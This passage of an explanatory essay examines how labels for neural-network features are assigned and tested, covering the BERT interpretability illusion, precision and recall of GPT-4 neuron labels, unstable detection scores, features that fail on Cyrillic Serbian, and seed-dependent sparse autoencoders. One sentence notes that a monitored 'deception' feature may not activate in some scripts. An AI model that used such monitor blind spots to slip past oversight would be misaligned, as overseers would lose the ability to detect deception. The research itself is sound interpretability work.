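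Running a network can't settle what counts as an error, as with the mop that activated a "dog" feature. If a network follows the matching algorithm on every input except one, where it treats two different faces as the same, an algorithm with that exception written in fits it better than the plain one. Geiger and colleagues consider two reasons to prefer the plain algorithm anyway and say that the network misrepresented the faces. The larger system might treat the answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the plain algorithm might be simpler and so a better guide to new cases. A trained network whose weights no longer change can't learn from its mistakes, so unless its developers train it further, the case for calling the activation an error rests mainly on simplicity or on the network's training history.

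## Labels given to features, checked on wider data

Researchers have fully worked out the mechanisms of only small networks. For larger models, most claims about what a feature stands for still rest on examples, and the philosopher Tim Räz thinks this makes the claims unreliable.

### Concepts specified by examples

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reviews three methods for image networks. One of them, *network dissection*, finds the parts of pictures that most activate a unit and compares them with parts that another program has labelled from a fixed list of concepts. In a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, one unit matched "airplane". But the best match can be wrong, because the right concept may not be on the list. Part of a picture can also show several things at once. Räz suggests that the network may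 respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

The second method, *feature visualisation*, computes an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. It needs no collection of photographs, but a person must still decide what the picture shows, and the result depends on the settings that keep it looking natural. In the third, *testing with concept activation vectors*, a user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples. A program finds the flat boundary that best separates their activations, then measures how closely the direction across that boundary is associated with one of the network's categories. The user can choose any concept, but the examples cover only part of its extension.

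Räz recommends combining methods. If feature visualisation and a direction fitted to a user's dog pictures both suggest the label "dog", this is better evidence than either result alone, because the methods have different weaknesses. He accepts that this is not proof. How much the agreement adds depends on whether the methods have different gaps. Network dissection and the user's examples might both lack photographs of wolves, and then neither could distinguish "dog" from "dog or wolf". A picture generated by feature visualisation avoids that gap, but if it shows a snout and pointed ears, it fits both labels.

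Räz also recommends synthetic pictures, whose makers know which body parts and textures each one contains. Researchers could check whether a method finds the concepts the makers put in. Räz notes that nobody yet has a principled system for labelling these intermediate concepts. The check would also cover only concepts the makers thought of.

Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, distinguish mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features. They raise the related problem that scientists who look for discoveries inside networks have to choose among many features that are not unique. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, would rather change the networks. Training can force a network's output to vary smoothly with its input, which makes one common kind of explanation less arbitrary. He hopes a similar constraint would make features less arbitrary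 too, but doesn't say which one.

### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a label can depend on which texts the observer uses. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and looked at the ten that most activated a unit in the last layer. The sentences came from the question site Quora, two sets of Wikipedia passages and a collection of novels.

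Among the Quora questions, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date, such as one about plans for a football stadium. In the novels, it responded most to sentences in which somebody takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the unit and no reason to doubt it.

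Unit 221 was not unusual. The researchers took 25 units at random and showed each unit's top ten sentences to pairs of annotators, who didn't know whether they were looking at top sentences or a random set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for units but in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the layer gave similar results to units, with patterns in 82 per cent of the sets.

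The team's main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and each collection has different sentences there. In the Quora collection, the 1 per cent of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. The effect remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10 per cent of sentences. Differences between annotators also contributed, since one reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

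A clear pattern in the top ten examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is special. Sparse autoencoders learn their directions through a sparsity objective, so their features may do better than BERT's units, but we can't tell from the top examples.

Some directions in BERT track the same thing in all four collections tested. For each common word, the researchers divided every collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. For 1.6 per cent of the pairs of units and words, the frequency rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. If the collections were independent, chance would produce this for about one pair in 100 million. Most of the words that showed such steady changes were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are".

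One remedy is to use a more varied collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels are safer because they come from the Pile, which combines many kinds of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit's strongest activations all came from one kind.

### Testing the cases that a label predicts

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the unit's activations on ten passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

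Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6 per cent of the units reached. They measured two quantities:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{cases that fit the label and activate the unit}}{\text{cases that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{cases that fit the label and activate the unit}}{\text{cases that activate the unit}}$$

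A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. To measure precision, the team had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence containing each word or phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large collection for text that activated the unit and had the model judge whether it fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that over 95 per cent were valid.

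Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. About a third of the cases that fitted a label didn't activate the unit, and half of the cases that activated the unit didn't fit the label. A unit labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels assigned to random units scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information. But GPT-4's own score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall, so it couldn't be used to identify the better labels among the 300.

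Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A higher cut-off would probably have raised recall, because the labels came from strong activations, but it would also have lowered precision.

They also showed why GPT-4's score missed so many errors. Suppose a unit activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong to include "2001", but this can affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.05 per cent. Asking for examples that fit the label produces "2001" immediately.

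The team's second test used interchange interventions. While the model processed "The year after 2023 is", they took the units with number labels and swapped in their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If those units carried the year, the model should have answered 2001. Across five such tasks, units chosen by GPT-4's labels mostly had no more effect than units chosen at random, although the number labels did somewhat better. Units chosen because their activations matched the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the layer contained usable information about the concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to which units held it.

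The labels can be vague. One reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the unit should activate on a question mark. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Such a label has no definite extension, so an observer trying to answer the reading question has to interpret the label as well as the feature. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

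### What the newer scores bound

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and they also show the labelling model some weaker activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gave the labelling model 40 activating passages, four from each tenth of the activation range. A scoring model then used the label to classify 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 that did not, in a test called *detection*.

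Suppose a feature activates on one passage in 1,000 and its label gets a perfect detection score. By the rule of three, the label's recall is at least about 94 per cent, and it wrongly covers at most about 6 per cent of the other passages. But there are 999 of those for every activating one, so the label could cover about 60 wrong passages for each right one, which is a precision of less than 2 per cent.

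Automatic labels do seem to be too broad. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they tend to have high recall and low precision. In its example, a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs elsewhere in the collection, the label will leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score. The researchers had a language model turn some of their labels into exact text patterns, and checked which passages matched. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers describe this check as informal, and it works best for features that depend on wording.

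In a different test, a model writes new passages that fit the label, and researchers check whether they activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that this test works like precision, whereas detection works like recall. A label that is too narrow can pass the writing test, as "dog" would for a feature that also responds to wolves, so researchers need both tests.

Another improvement is to choose the non-activating passages more carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 passages that leave the feature inactive but activate another feature with a similar direction. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for wolves, the test for the label "dog" would then include passages about wolves. This method doesn't help test the label against a rival interpretation that no neighbouring feature represents.

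Sparse autoencoders can also create features with exceptions. In a problem that the transcoder study calls *feature absorption*, a feature for words that start with L stays inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" is active. Training encourages this because one active feature can then represent what would otherwise take two. The first feature's extension is "starts with L, except 'lion'", so its accurate label sounds contrived, like "grue".

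*DECODE* (2026) compared an automatic method with expert judgements that sorted 16,384 features into five categories. The automatic method recognised 10 per cent of the features in the "noisy activation" category as noisy and called 58 per cent of them well explained. Each of the three experts judged only about 100 features by hand, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. The features they judged by hand were also unusually ambiguous, so the method may do better on typical ones.

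Even the scores themselves are unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the labels of about 250 features in each of two language models, then changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored them again. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time, and the team calls anything below 0.5 poor. These are the values for detection, the most stable of their four tests:

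| What changed between scorings | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of activating passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The choice of passages matters far more than the choice of labelling model. The average score over all features was fairly steady for Pythia, between 0.66 and 0.69 on four collections, where 0.5 is chance. But the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, so an auditor who trusts a feature because of its high score may be relying largely on luck. Some features may respond to only one kind of text, which would explain part of the variation between collections, but not the variation between draws from a single collection. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the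 scores are consistent, so a label could have a perfectly stable score and still be too broad.

### One sentence in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, varies the wider data without changing its meaning. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. If a feature stands for Olympic athletes, it should respond the same way to a text in either alphabet.

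Karne took 300 sentences from news, travel and children's articles, with translations into Russian and Serbian, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google. He selected features that activated both on an English sentence and on a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose published label described content rather than spelling or language. He then checked how often these features stayed inactive on other versions of the same sentence. In layer 53, the deepest of the four layers he tested, he found:

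| Version of the sentence | Feature inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" activated on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. The overall pattern was the same with labels from a second labelling model and in two smaller versions of Gemma.

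Karne selected the features for activating on English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. This can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, since he selected on neither. He suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large web archive, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent, and by one estimate 70 per cent of Serbian use is in the Latin alphabet. This order fits his explanation, but he hasn't tested it by varying the training data. He also notes that a more general feature may activate in place of the missing one, so the network may still represent the sentence as being about an athlete.

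For these features, "Olympic athletes, in widely used languages and scripts" predicts activations better than "Olympic athletes", so a labeller who prefers the shorter label will choose one that is too broad. Whether the lack of activation on Cyrillic text is an error or part of what the feature means is again the correctness question. Either way, an auditor who monitors a "deception" feature needs to know if there are scripts in which it doesn't activate.

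### Whether people and networks extend examples alike

These failures would be rare if people and networks generally extended examples in the same way. A labeller who saw 50 dogs would then think of the concept the network had learned, and the rival concepts would be of only philosophical interest.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference to things far away. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble the position of each molecule, and only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, help to predict what happens elsewhere. Wentworth suggests that most systems have short summaries of this kind, that these summaries correspond to the concepts people ordinarily use, and that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. The hypothesis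 resembles the appeal to natural kinds, but adds the claim that a concept is natural because it carries the information that matters at a distance.

If the hypothesis is right, it would exclude most nonsensical rivals, because arbitrary lists of cases make poor summaries. It is less clear whether it can choose between close rivals. One learner might keep the features "dog" and "wolf" while another keeps "dog or wolf" and "wolf", as in the example of two networks with identical outputs. The two learners could then agree on the summary and still have different features.

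In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained in different ways, and even on different kinds of data, come to represent the world more alike as they grow. They gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the ones that work, and networks tend toward simple solutions. They also compared picture networks with language models, using captioned pictures. For each picture, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in the picture network had captions that were among the nearest neighbours of its own caption in the language model. The overlap was greater for better language models.

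The highest agreement was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. That is well above chance, since with 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours. But more than eight neighbours in ten differed, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this difference is noise or real disagreement. They also noted that pictures and texts contain different information, which limits how far the networks could converge. Some other popular measures of similarity rise with layer width when the sample is small, so they can suggest convergence among large networks that have little in common.

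Karne's sentences are a small test of whether representations of different languages converge within one network. On average, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39 per cent of the features active for either sentence, against 13 per cent for unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that the network represents meaning across languages, but the labels still failed on Serbian, so partial convergence isn't enough to make a particular label reliable.

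A high neighbour score wouldn't be enough either, because two networks can both represent dogs as most similar to other dogs and then to wolves, while a feature in one includes wolves and a feature in the other doesn't. The most useful test would compare people's judgements with the feature's activations on cases that fit one rival label but not another.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that AI systems need to share people's concepts before anyone can align their values with people's. They write that representations similar to people's provide clues but don't guarantee that a network uses concepts as people do. They use Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". All three meanings fit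 the same scenes, so even checking the word against every scene could not show which is right.

Rane and colleagues think people mostly overcome such problems because they have similar bodies and experiences and correct misunderstandings in conversation. Two people may imagine different apples and still understand each other. A model shares less of this background, so Rane and colleagues want a higher standard of proof for it. They would like AI systems to adapt to the people they talk to, as people adapt to one another. This might work for the words a model uses, but a labeller can't settle what the label "dog" covers by talking with a feature.

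One example of a mismatch is a network that learned to call a picture "wolf" when it had snow in the background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers deliberately chose training pictures that would produce this result. It does show that "wolf" and "snow" can both be plausible accounts of what a network has learned, even though no person would confuse them.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

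If networks and people shared a fixed stock of concepts, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the type most researchers then preferred. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features.

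The network was identical in every run, so the differences came from the autoencoders. They weaken the inference from "the autoencoder has a feature for this" to "the network has a concept of this". They don't refute the claim that networks converge, because two lists of directions can describe the same activations in different ways. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "guilt and shame" should check whether it also appears when the autoencoder is trained with another random seed. If it does, the feature is less likely to be an accident of the starting weights, though every autoencoder in the comparison could still share a bias towards sparse descriptions.

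Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a list is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete inventory of the features the network really uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude with *constructive empiricism*, the view that a scientific theory only has to predict observations correctly and needn't describe hidden reality. A researcher who takes this view can use a feature for prediction and control without claiming that it is one of the model's own concepts. To predict with the feature, she still needs a label that holds for new inputs.

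Some interpretability researchers accept that networks represent many things as directions, but doubt that every direction stands for something simple in the input. One difficulty is that simple concepts are hard to count. Suppose a network represents three animals (dog, wolf, fox) and three settings (snow, grass, indoors), each with its own direction. An autoencoder with six entries can describe every picture by activating two of them. With nine entries, it can give each combination its own entry, such as "wolf in snow", and activate only one. Sparsity favours the nine entries, although the network uses six directions. Adding more entries would lengthen the list without bringing it closer to what the network does.

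Other directions may have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have one too. The counter could be 3 both when the model processes a recipe and when it processes a legal contract. Its meaning would come from how later layers use it, and a label based on the 50 passages that activate it most would describe whatever those passages happened to have in common.
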